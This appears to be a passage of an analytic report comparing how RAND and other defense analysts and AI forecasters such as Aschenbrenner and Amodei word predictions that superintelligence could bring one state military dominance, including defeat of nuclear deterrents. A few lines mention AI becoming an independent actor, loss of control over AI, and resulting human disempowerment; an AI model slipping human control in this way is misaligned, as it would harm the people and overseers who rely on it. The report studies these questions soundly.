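# Cautious Think Tanks and Confident AI Forecasters on Whether Superhuman AI Would Bring Military Dominance

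## What is being predicted, and how can cautious and confident wording be compared?

AI researchers and scholars of war disagree about how very capable AI would change the balance of military power. The strongest prediction is that the first state to control AI far beyond human ability could impose its will on every other state, including those with nuclear weapons. Some AI company leaders and forecasters consider this outcome probable. Defense research organizations, such as RAND in the United States, usually write only that something like it might happen.

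One statement from each side gives the flavor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that it "seems likely" superintelligence would let its owner take out a rival's nuclear deterrent preemptively. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that advanced AI "might enable" a decisive "wonder weapon", RAND's term for a suddenly emerging, AI-enabled capability that gives its first owner a decisive advantage. (Jim Mitre works at RAND, though the testimony carries the usual notice that its opinions are the author's alone.)

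Aschenbrenner may be confident where Mitre is not, but their statements also have different subjects, so one person could consistently believe both. Aschenbrenner's statement is about superintelligence and nuclear forces, and it assumes a lead over the rival. Mitre's is about a broader class of AI, and the example that follows it is a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace.

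### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. Mitre counts both human-level and superhuman-level systems as AGI, so under its definition, a claim that AGI "might" do something covers every system from an AI programmer of ordinary skill upward.

Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) mentions a higher bar, AI that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. A forecaster's date for AGI is not a date for superintelligence.

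A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first company or state to build superintelligence will gain this advantage. In their account of the argument, AI systems first take over the work of improving AI. The leader's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small head start in AI capability keeps growing. The leader uses its growing advantage to develop new weapons and defenses, and at some point can neutralize its opponents easily. The argument assumes that the leader can keep its own AI under control. People who reject that assumption but accept the rest tend to expect human extinction or permanent disempowerment instead of a victorious state.

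### Why nuclear retaliation is the hardest test

A secure second strike is the ability to survive a nuclear attack and inflict unacceptable damage in return. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, said on the podcast of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours that a first strike is suicidal as long as both sides have this ability. To protect it, the United States spreads its weapons across land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, Britain relies on submarines alone, and Russia and China move some of their missiles around on large trucks.

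A splendid first strike is an attack that destroys or disables all of an enemy's means of retaliation. Lalwani uses the phrase only for destroying the whole arsenal, and lists two other ways to defeat a second strike: cutting the command and communication networks that would order the retaliation, and building missile defenses good enough to stop it. Mitre extends the phrase to a splendid first *cyber* strike. A reader who sees the phrase in a paper on AI therefore has to check what the strike is supposed to destroy.

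Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, explained in the same interview why this matters so much. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and US conventional forces are far superior, yet US leverage over Russia has firm limits, because Russia can raise the risk of nuclear war over anything it cares about enough. Between nuclear powers, resolve and willingness to run risks count for more than the balance of forces. Faster economic growth, better drones and superhuman hackers would therefore not amount to dominance by themselves.

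The test is also close to all-or-nothing. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, Winter-Levy noted, so one that escapes would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, which would be a superb rate in almost any other kind of warfare. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all ten only about 60 percent of the time.

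### The two groups of authors

"Defense research organizations" here means institutes that study military and security questions largely for governments, with RAND as the main example. Mitre describes RAND as nonprofit and nonpartisan, with demanding internal review of its research publications. Security scholars at universities and at think tanks such as Carnegie take part in the same debate, though they have different employers. "The AI community" means the people who run or work at AI companies, and the researchers and forecasters who write about where the technology is going.

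The two groups overlap. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, includes contributions from both Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and James Fearon, a political scientist known for work on the causes of war. RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council's top officials. Amadori and colleagues draw on both a RAND paper and Aschenbrenner when they list the weapons that believers in dominance expect from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a great deal of AI safety research, has also given grants to RAND. The labels therefore describe where an author works and publishes, and are a poor guide to what any one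 author believes.

### How analysts put odds into words

Estimative language is the use of words such as "might", "plausible" and "likely" in place of a numerical probability. US intelligence agencies have worried about it for longer than anyone else discussed in this report. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote the standard account of the problem in 1964.

In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled an official estimate from March 1951 that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". The chairman of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

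Kent's remedy was a chart of five terms, from "almost certainly not" to "almost certain", each with a percentage and a margin. "Probable" meant 75 percent, give or take about 12 points. Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" objected that such definitions gave language a false precision, and Kent gave up on making the chart official.

Half a century later the US agencies did have an official scale. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rulebook of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, better known by its number, ICD 203, sets seven bands:

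- almost no chance: 1–5%
- very unlikely: 5–20%
- unlikely: 20–45%
- roughly even chance: 45–55%
- likely: 55–80%
- very likely: 80–95%
- almost certain: 95–99%

ICD 203 also separates likelihood, which concerns the event, from confidence, which concerns the quantity and quality of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst can give even odds on both a coin toss and a coup, but with high confidence about the coin toss and very little about the coup. To keep readers from confusing the two, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The distinction is needed in writing about superintelligence because there is no precedent to reason from. An author could coherently call an outcome likely or unlikely with low confidence, but authors outside the intelligence community rarely spell out such a position.

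The rulebook binds only US intelligence agencies. RAND analysts may well pick up its habits from officials trained on it, but neither they nor AI forecasters have to follow it, so readers cannot assume that "likely" means 55 to 80 percent in either group's writing.

Even official definitions help only when readers can see them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. Among people who saw the words alone, the answers overlapped with the official ranges by 32 percent on average. Printing the official range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66 percent. A link to a table of definitions barely helped (39 percent), since fewer than half of those given the link clicked on it. Almost no public document about AI and military power has numbers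 beside its probability words, so the relevant result is the 32 percent overlap among people who saw the words alone.

### Why "might" and "could" have no band

People agree much more on the probability conveyed by some words than by others. In the 1960s, David Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers as a companion to Kent's essay. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* counted a word as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 percent of people put it within 10 percentage points of the most common answer. "Likely" easily met that standard, as did Aschenbrenner's phrase "seems likely", which the analysts placed at about 70 percent. "Might", "could" and "possibly" did not. A later synthesis of 20 studies, summarized in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), also found broad agreement on most of 52 expressions, with "possible" as the notable exception.

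The largest recent set of answers comes from Adam Kucharski's online quiz, which had 5,174 participants, mostly British and American volunteers. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated how they translated each phrase. The table compares their answers with three official or semi-official scales, including the British one from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

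| Expression | Kent, 1964 | ODNI | UK government | Quiz median (middle 80% of answers), from Thimons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95–100% | 95% (90–99%) |
| Likely or probable | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 75% (60–85%) |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 20% (5–30%) |
| Might | no odds | no band | no band | 40% (15–60%) |
| Could | no odds | no band | no band | 40% (15–60%) |

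The blanks are deliberate because Kent kept "possible", along with "could", "may" and "might", for things that are neither certain nor impossible and whose odds the analyst cannot state. Analysts used "possible" to flag something for contingency planning, and US agencies still used it this way in 2007. *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran’s Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) reprints that estimate's glossary, in which "might" and "may" mark cases where analysts cannot assess the likelihood, generally because information is missing, sketchy or fragmentary. "We cannot rule out" marks an event that analysts think improbable but too serious to leave out. On that usage, a "might" about wonder weapons would be a refusal to estimate the odds rather than a low estimate, but ordinary readers take it to mean something like 40 percent.

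Kent noticed that "could" is also ambiguous because it often describes a capability. "The Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean only that they have the engineers. Much writing about AI and nuclear weapons has the same ambiguity. "Superintelligence could find submarines" can be a claim that physics allows it or a forecast that it may happen in the 2030s. Evidence that it is physically possible is only weak evidence for the forecast.

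People may also tend to use words like "possible" and "might" for extreme outcomes. *Top scores are possible, bottom scores are certain* (Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon, 2013) used bell-shaped ranges of outcomes, in which the largest and smallest results are both rare, and found that people tended to attach "possible" to the largest. If writers use these words the same way, "AGI might enable a wonder weapon" describes the most extreme outcome its author can imagine and gives little information about the middle of the range.

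The UK government warns British analysts about conditional wording such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which implies a judgment without making clear what the judgment is. Much of the literature on AGI and security takes this form.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how much the word "might" can leave unstated. Suppose dominance requires four things: superintelligence arrives by 2035, one state has a long lead in it, that state converts the lead into fielded systems before its rivals respond, and those systems defeat the rivals' second strike. The probability that all four happen is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are illustrative and do not come from any forecaster.

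| Step, given the steps above it | Skeptical author | Confident author |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by 2035 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| One state has a long lead | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fielded systems before rivals respond | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Defeat of the second strike | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.018, about 2% | 0.403, about 40% |

The totals differ by a factor of 22, although the two authors never differ by more than a factor of 2.7 on any one step. Both could truthfully write that AI "might" bring military dominance. The typical quiz participant took "might happen" to mean a 40 percent chance, which is close to the confident author's estimate but about twenty times the skeptic's.

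On the ICD 203 scale, the confident author's 40 percent counts as "unlikely". Kent recognized that calling a 30 percent chance of something important "improbable" makes it sound negligible when it is highly significant. A 40 percent chance that one state comes to dominate all the others would justify a great deal of government attention, whatever it is called.

A third author might share the skeptic's doubts about the first two steps (0.5 and 0.3) and the confident author's view of the last two (0.8 and 0.8). If a state did have superintelligence and a long lead, this author would put the chance of dominance at 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent, and could fairly call it "likely". The same author would put the overall chance of dominance by 2035 at about 10 percent. An author can therefore be confident in a conditional forecast, which applies only if something else happens first, and still think the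 outcome is unlikely overall. Many apparent disagreements between forecasters and defense analysts could arise because one side is estimating the conditional probability and the other the overall probability.

Multiplying the probabilities of the four steps covers only one path to dominance. There may be others, since a short lead might be enough, or a state might get its way while leaving its rival's missiles intact. Including those paths would raise the total. The four steps also omit the assumption that the leading state keeps control of its own AI, and adding it would lower the total. The steps also depend on one another. If superintelligence came through a sudden burst of AI-driven research, a long lead and fast conversion into weapons would both become more probable, so each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened.

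### Five points of comparison

ODNI tells analysts to address the "likelihood, timing, and nature" of an outcome and to state any assumption that their argument depends on. Those instructions give four points on which to compare a RAND paper with an AI forecaster's essay: the probability word, the date, the mechanism and the condition. A fifth point, not taken from ODNI, is where the caveats appear.

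A comparison has to take the probability word from the sentence that makes the specific claim, because authors use different words for different claims. Situational Awareness uses "will" for a decisive military advantage in general, "seems likely" for the defeat of a nuclear deterrent, and "plausible" for the claim that a lead of only months could be enough. Comparing that "will" with Mitre's "might" would exaggerate the gap in confidence.

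The next thing to compare is the condition each author attaches to the prediction, such as superintelligence, a two-year lead or a rival that stands still, and whether the author says how probable that condition is. Kent described analysts who, faced with a question they could not answer, wrote that something would probably continue "but only if" several other things held, and left the reader to estimate how likely those things were.

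Dates need the same care, since one author can assign very different probabilities to a claim about 2030 and a claim about "eventually". Vague dates are nearly as ambiguous as vague odds. In Wark's survey, 19 percent of respondents took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30 percent two to four, and 34 percent two to five.

Specialists can check a prediction more easily when it names a mechanism. If an author says that AI will find submarines by combining data from thousands of sensors, people who know about sonar and the ocean can object. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy separated such arguments, which extend what states already do, from the argument that AI may invent methods nobody can now foresee. A superintelligence presumably would invent things, but nobody can test the second argument against present knowledge, so an author who relies on it ought to be less sure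 of the details.

Comparing wording also requires checking where the caveats appear, because a caveat changes what readers take away when it is in the sentence that makes the claim, but mostly protects the author when it is in a footnote. The 2007 estimate on Iran opened with a high-confidence judgment that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. A footnote explained that "program" excluded declared uranium enrichment, the activity that US sanctions policy targeted, and the next clause added that Iran was at least keeping the option of a weapon open. According to Treverton, both qualifications were lost in the public uproar over the opening words.

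## What do defense research organizations actually say?

Most defense analysts write that advanced AI could overturn the balance of military power and advise governments to prepare for that, but they decline to say how likely it is or when it might happen. On the whole, they hedge most about whether AGI will arrive, less about what it would do to the military balance, and least about what governments should do in the meantime.

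### Superintelligence in RAND's 2018 paper

In May and June 2017, RAND held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. Each had 15 to 19 participants, including AI researchers, nuclear-weapons experts and US officials. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports the results.

The participants discussed four possible futures for AI: a plateau, steady progress, a sudden but limited jump, and superintelligence. Geist and Lohn focused on steady progress and the limited jump, in which AI becomes far more capable but still makes mistakes and remains worse than people in some ways. They wrote that superintelligence had "only limited relevance" to nuclear war because it would make the world unrecognizable and either save humanity or destroy it. They also noted that most AI experts did not seem to consider it imminent or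 inevitable.

People who expect dominance are thinking of a different case, a superintelligence that obeys one government. Geist and Lohn took their two outcomes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that a superintelligence would either solve humanity's problems or wipe humanity out. They did not examine what the United States or China might do with a superintelligence it controlled, so their paper does not support the claim that RAND judged superintelligence would fail against nuclear deterrence.

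They were surprisingly bold about less capable AI. They wrote that "in an extreme case" AI could make nuclear war winnable, but added that it would take much less to make the world more dangerous, since AI need only cast doubt on whether a state could retaliate. A system for tracking missile launchers would be destabilizing if rivals merely believed it worked. Overall, the participants agreed that AI had "significant potential" to upset the foundations of nuclear stability by 2040, though they disagreed about how.

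Geist and Lohn sorted the workshop participants' opinions into three camps. "Complacents" thought the technical problems were too hard for even advanced AI, "Alarmists" feared that an algorithm that barely worked would frighten an adversary into striking first, and "Subversionists" expected adversaries to trick or hack whatever AI the other side built. At the second workshop, a group dominated by nuclear-security experts had more faith in AI than a group that included a prominent machine-learning researcher. The first group concluded that AI could let a state track and target its enemy's retaliatory forces. The second disagreed, arguing that learning systems are inherently easy to fool, so states could use false inputs to hide their launchers. These were two small groups on a single day, so they are weak evidence about the professions at large.

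The paper gives a date for its forecast, which is rare in this literature. Geist and Lohn wrote that it "does not seem unreasonable to expect" that by 2040 an AI system might play "aspects or stages" of military wargames at superhuman levels. The wording is so soft that it is hard to imagine what could prove the forecast wrong.

### Whether AGI will arrive

RAND launched its Geopolitics of AGI Initiative in December 2023. In February 2025 Mitre and Joel Predd, a senior engineer at RAND, published the paper on which Mitre's Senate testimony the following month was based. They called AGI's emergence "plausible" and wrote that its pace, and the world after it, were "shrouded in a cloud of uncertainty". The testimony gives no probability or forecast date, and it mentions timing only in a hypothetical, where Mitre asks what the government would do if an AI lab announced "in the next few years"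 that it could produce the equivalent of a million top programmers at the touch of a button. According to the summary of a talk Mitre gave that June, AGI was "not yet a reality" but might come soon enough to need planning.

"Plausible" makes more sense as a planning assumption than as an estimate, since it could describe either a 5 percent or a 60 percent chance. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, accept AGI as a "technically credible possibility" because they think the opposite assumption is too dangerous. If analysts assumed that AGI was not coming and it came, the United States would be "intellectually bankrupt" at that moment. This argument rests on the consequences of being wrong and would hold even if AGI were quite unlikely, so Mitre and Predd can make it without estimating the odds. Kent's colleagues used "possible" in much the same way.

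RAND's analysts did not settle on firmer language about AGI in 2026. In June, Root (2026) wrote in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* of the "possible emergence" of AGI and its "not-yet-quantified risks". A month later, Jackson (2026) referred in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* to "existing and potentially much more advanced" AGI or superintelligent systems, which can be read as saying that some AGI already exists. RAND evidently has no house position on whether AGI has arrived, and it may not need one because definitions of AGI vary so much.

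Writers at other institutions are often more doubtful. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defense think tank, carries on its website The Dispatch's *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which states that "no one knows how to define what AGI is", whether it is possible, or whether humans could control it or survive it. This is a confident claim about what nobody knows, and it supports skeptics no more than believers. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, by a security scholar, mentions superintelligence with the caveat "should it ever materialize" and limits its analysis to existing technology. Such essays should not be counted as evidence against dominance, because they address a different topic.

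Some security institutions do put a date on AGI. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, mainly finds that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including the possibility of AGI or superintelligence "in the coming five years". The summary of the volume by Kreps and colleagues does not hedge on whether AGI will arrive. It starts from the premise that humanity "approaches the technological capacity" to develop AGI, and calls a more intense race between the leading AI powers "likely".

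### What AGI would do to the military balance

The host of the podcast The Trajectory summarized Predd's advice to leaders as treating AGI as deeply uncertain but assuming it will be transformational if it arrives. This is a fairly confident conditional forecast. But "transformational" is a much weaker claim than "dominant", and RAND uses weaker language about dominance.

Mitre's testimony lists five problems. AGI "might" enable a wonder weapon, "might" shift the balance of global power, "might" teach nonexperts to make dangerous weapons and "might" become an independent actor, while the race for it "could" bring instability. Mitre presumably does not think these very different events are equally probable, but senators could not tell from the wording which one to worry about most.

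Mitre also describes more limited consequences than the name "decisive weapon" implies. He lists disruption of the military balance "in key theaters", a greater risk of proliferation and a faster technological race. Those would be serious, but they fall well short of one state imposing its will on every other. In his Senate testimony, Mitre mentions nuclear forces only as a comparison, in a passage about arms races. He neither predicts there that AI would overcome a nuclear deterrent nor rejects that prediction.

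Mitre said more firmly in its testimony that the history of military innovation suggests the ability to adopt a technology matters more than being first to invent it. If that holds for AGI, a state could build it first and still lose ground to a rival whose armed forces used it better. Believers in dominance can reply that a superintelligence would help with its own adoption by designing the weapons and planning the factories. History cannot settle this, because no earlier technology could do that.

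*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) is RAND's most detailed answer so far. It divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense.

The researchers concluded that AI will not remove the fog of war and might make it worse. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, they expect the side that is hiding to use a "fog of war machine", AI software that coordinates decoys, moves troops when satellites cannot see them, generates fake radio traffic and sometimes reveals real forces to add to the confusion. The side that is searching has to combine data from many sensors into one picture. This problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method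 guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. The researchers also note that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it does not have.

This is a good argument against perfect knowledge of the battlefield, but a weaker argument that hiders will usually win, because NP-hardness concerns the worst cases. Delivery companies routinely find good enough routes even though their routing problems are NP-hard. Whether a particular country's decoys would fool a particular rival's sensors is an empirical question.

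Burdette and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about cyber defense. Attackers now need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders must protect everything. If AI writes software with far fewer flaws, attackers have less to exploit. But AI security tools become targets themselves, and an adversary who takes one over may gain access to the entire network. In Mitre's example of a wonder weapon, AI instead helps the attacker. Both could be right if, for example, attackers benefit first, while defenders are still replacing old software.

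Military dominance also depends partly on how far quantity can offset quality. Burdette and colleagues used the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition dating from the First World War, in which a force's strength equals the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. In 1945, Germany's Me 262 jet was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, but by this law three times as many P-51s would have matched it, because three squared is nine. Similarly, 950 cheap drones would beat 300 jets that are each nine times as lethal, because 950² (902,500) is greater than 9 × 300² (810,000).

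The paper suggests that 9 to 1 is probably about the largest advantage in quality that anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent. Someone who expects superintelligence would dispute that ceiling, since it comes from a war in which humans designed all the aircraft. The square law is harder to get around, because in a war of attrition, ten times the numbers would cancel even a 100 to 1 advantage in quality. The law applies much less to an attack that disables the enemy's command network in the first hour.

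RAND's summary calls the work a "preliminary assessment" and says that researchers are still at an early stage in understanding how AI will change warfighting. The findings "suggest" that the US military "might" need to change how it operates. ScienceBlog reported the same findings with much less caution, writing that the cheaper swarm wins "every time". RAND researchers can be quite confident about superintelligence, but mostly about what it will be unable to do. The study's firmest claims concern limits, such as the point that no AI can analyze missing data. Edward Geist, whose publication list at RAND includes the study, also has a 2025 paper there titled *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*.

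RAND's European branch was less willing to commit itself. In *Strategic competition in the age of AI*, Black, Eken and colleagues (2024) named "deep uncertainty" about AI's impacts as one of their most important findings. RAND's summary for decision makers includes a table of impacts that lists effects on nuclear weapons separately from "Prospects for AGI and non-alignment", which it places among the broad trends. The highest level on the table's severity scale is "catastrophic", which includes existential threats. Black and colleagues were evidently willing to consider extreme outcomes, but they thought that whether each issue becomes a risk or an opportunity depends on how quickly and effectively states adapt.

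### Other institutions, and an exception

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, defense analyst Iskander Rehman wrote that it is "certainly possible" that superintelligence will give its first owner a wonder weapon able to disable enemy command systems and outwit any opponent. A sufficiently advanced AI could also find submarines from tiny disturbances in water temperature. But Rehman thinks it "likely" that superintelligence would only speed up the old contest between hiders and finders, and "unlikely" that AI would fundamentally change nuclear competition. Any decisive lead might be short-lived, because AI would improve decoys and camouflage as well as sensors.

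Rehman's essay is more informative than most because it uses "likely" and "unlikely", words that readers understand in roughly the same way, though "unlikely" can still leave a substantial chance of a fundamental change. The essay is not an independent second opinion, because Rehman researched it as a senior political scientist at RAND and thanks Mitre, Predd and Geist for comments on a draft. Geist also co-wrote the 2018 paper. Several of the best-known cautious texts come from a small circle of colleagues, so their agreement should count for less than agreement among unconnected researchers.

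*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a guest contribution by Leo Keay to the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. Keay argues that AGI is more likely to appear as swarms of specialized models than as one machine strategist. One model might map how a war could escalate while another estimates how an adversary sees the situation, much as national security staffs divide the work today. Keay used language models to run hundreds of simulated crises, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and found that decisive victories were rare. However, the simulations were about nuclear strategy in wars between the existing powers, and Keay does not describe giving one side a superintelligence, so they provide little evidence about what would happen if one side had one.

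The clearest exception is *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, from Marine Corps University Press, in which Zweibelson predicts that AI exceeding human cognition "will result in an immediate and total disruption" of strategic thought and the future of war. Zweibelson, who has worked in the defense community for more than three decades, calls AGI the ultimate asymmetric weapon, exceeding even nuclear precedents, and argues that conventional military frameworks cannot contain or manage it. Few AI forecasters make stronger claims, but Zweibelson's reasoning differs from theirs. An AI that nobody can contain does not obviously give one state dominance, and the article explores a "phantasmal war" that destroys the cohesion of societies, which is quite different from a disarming strike on missiles and submarines.

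The table compares the main texts on the five points from the previous section.

| Text | Claim and probability word | Date | Mechanism | Condition | Where the caveats are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geist and Lohn, 2018 | AI "could" make nuclear war winnable | By 2040 | Tracking launchers | An "extreme case"; superintelligence set aside | In the claim and the summary |
| Black and colleagues, 2024 | "Deep uncertainty" about impacts | None in the key findings | Many, from deepfakes to nuclear effects | How well states adapt | First key finding |
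| Mitre, 2025 | AGI "might enable" a decisive wonder weapon | None | Finding flaws in cyberdefenses | AGI arrives, which is "plausible" | In the claim |
| Modern War Institute (Rehman) | Wonder weapon "certainly possible"; fundamental change to nuclear competition "unlikely" | None | Better sensors against better deception | Superintelligence arrives | In the claim and the paragraphs after it |
| Burdette, 2026 | Fog of war "might" thicken; cyber defense "could" gain | None in the summary | Decoys; software with fewer flaws | Militaries reorganize around AI | In the summary |
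| RUSI (Keay) | Many specialized models "more plausible" than one superintelligence | None for AGI | Mapping paths of escalation | Highly capable AI emerges | In the claim |
| Zweibelson | "Will" bring total disruption | "The coming decade" | Attack on social cohesion | AI exceeds human cognition | Attached to the form of the war, less to the disruption |

Most of these researchers put their caveats where readers will see them, but press coverage does not always do the same. The Washington Times (2025) opened its story on Mitre's testimony by reporting that RAND was warning lawmakers to prepare for "the sudden emergence" of AI wonder weapons in cyberspace, and the word "might" appeared only a few lines later, in a quotation.

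### What governments should do

The same institutions use firmer language when they give advice, replacing "might" with "should" and "must". Geist and Lohn could not predict which of their scenarios would come true, "if any", but wrote that "we need to begin considering" AI's effect on nuclear security. Black and colleagues found deep uncertainty, then listed issues "demanding urgent action". RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* acknowledges that nobody can know AI's course with certainty, then immediately sets out what policymakers should "therefore" do.

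An analyst can, without contradiction, be nearly certain that governments should plan for AGI while having almost no idea whether it will come. Suppose, for illustration, that a contingency plan costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if AGI arrived suddenly. The plan is worth making if the chance of a sudden arrival is above 0.1 percent. Much of RAND's advice is similarly inexpensive. In a video that accompanies the testimony, Mitre recommends that officials learn what current AI can do, experiment with military uses, and prepare plans for a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead.

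Some RAND authors look for policies that would be sensible whichever forecast is right. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster first, however AGI develops. They recommend a more resilient AI ecosystem and better means of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and say that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) write that humanity can benefit from AI only if people keep meaningful agency alongside AI systems and rival powers have a security architecture stable enough to give them time to secure that agency.

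Analysts can also justify preparing for war without believing that superintelligence would bring dominance, because a state may act on a false belief about its rival. RAND's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that the United States or China "may fear being subjugated" by the other's superintelligence, and great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. Mitre similarly told the Senate that perceptions of AGI could become as critical as the technology itself. The danger is real even if superintelligence would not expose any hidden submarines. An analyst can therefore write about the risk of an AGI race without endorsing the prediction that someone could win it.

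Even a small chance that AI would bring military dominance can justify inexpensive planning and robust policies, but other advice involves larger trade-offs. Burdette and colleagues want the US military to look for ways to use AI that exploit mass and deception, and a force rebuilt around expendable robots would have fewer of the expensive aircraft the military buys now. In the video, Mitre calls it "critical" to look for military uses of AI, including possible pathways to a wonder weapon. Rehman suggests that US officials tone down sweeping claims about AI *Wunderwaffen*, since such talk could worsen a nuclear competition with Russia and China that the United States may no longer be able to afford to dominate. A government could search quietly and boast less. But it would need an estimate of the odds of success to decide how much the search is worth, and Mitre, who says only "might," does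 not give one.

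## What do AI company leaders and forecasters actually say?

In June 2024, Aschenbrenner made one of the fullest cases that superhuman AI would bring military dominance. He called the defeat of a rival's nuclear deterrent likely and wrote that a lead of a couple of years on superintelligence "would mean complete dominance". Other writers on the AI side use much the same reasoning but are usually more hesitant about nuclear weapons.

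This literature often merges three claims: that powerful AI is near, that it would let one state dominate the others, and that it would defeat nuclear deterrence. Trends in computing power and test scores are good evidence about when powerful AI might arrive. They are much weaker evidence about how quickly a state could turn new ideas into fielded weapons, and almost no evidence about whether nuclear-armed submarines can stay hidden.

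### When powerful AI might arrive

Aschenbrenner was less sure of when AGI would arrive than of what would follow. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", and he gave the date as "~2027?" in the essay on military power.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors released AI 2027, a detailed scenario, in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of the year. They presented this as roughly the most likely course of events, but said that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. They also considered their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest. A forecaster who spreads the odds over two decades might give even the most likely year only 15 percent.

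Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Millions of copies could run at once, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Powerful AI is less capable than Aschenbrenner's superintelligence, in which billions of automated scientists are each much smarter than the smartest human.

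In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that there was a "decent chance" that powerful AI would arrive within one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) restated this as a "strong belief" that the world would face such AI within a year or two, though it also quoted his remark that continued progress "is not certain". In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was "likely" if the scaling laws, the trends by which models improve as developers use more computing power, held for only another year or two. In September, he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI to improve more slowly, partly because it had been advancing so fast since roughly the summer.

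Even the most cautious company document forecasts much more capable AI fairly soon. In OpenAI's paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) wrote that much of the argument over timing had narrowed to whether it would take two years or ten. They considered both very short compared with the time security institutions need to change. RAND's analysts make a much weaker claim, calling AGI "plausible".

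### How better AI would become better weapons

Aschenbrenner argues that a state with superintelligence would put billions of automated scientists and engineers to work day and night. They would make a century of progress in military research in less than a decade. Robots would automate physical labor, so factories would multiply and produce "millions of missile interceptors" and "billions of drones".

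Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much such a lead could matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched the US-led coalition in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mostly in guided weapons, sensors and stealth, and writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence "could" be as decisive.

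The numbers in this argument are consistent. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a two-year lead would equal about 20 years of ordinary military research. But at that pace, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years, far less than the technological gap in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner also claims that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, though he calls this only "plausible", and it would require a much faster burst of progress at the start.

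The comparison also has limits. The coalition led in weapons that its troops already had and knew how to use, whereas a lead in AI would start as a lead in ideas. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the Gulf War is evidence only about conventional war.

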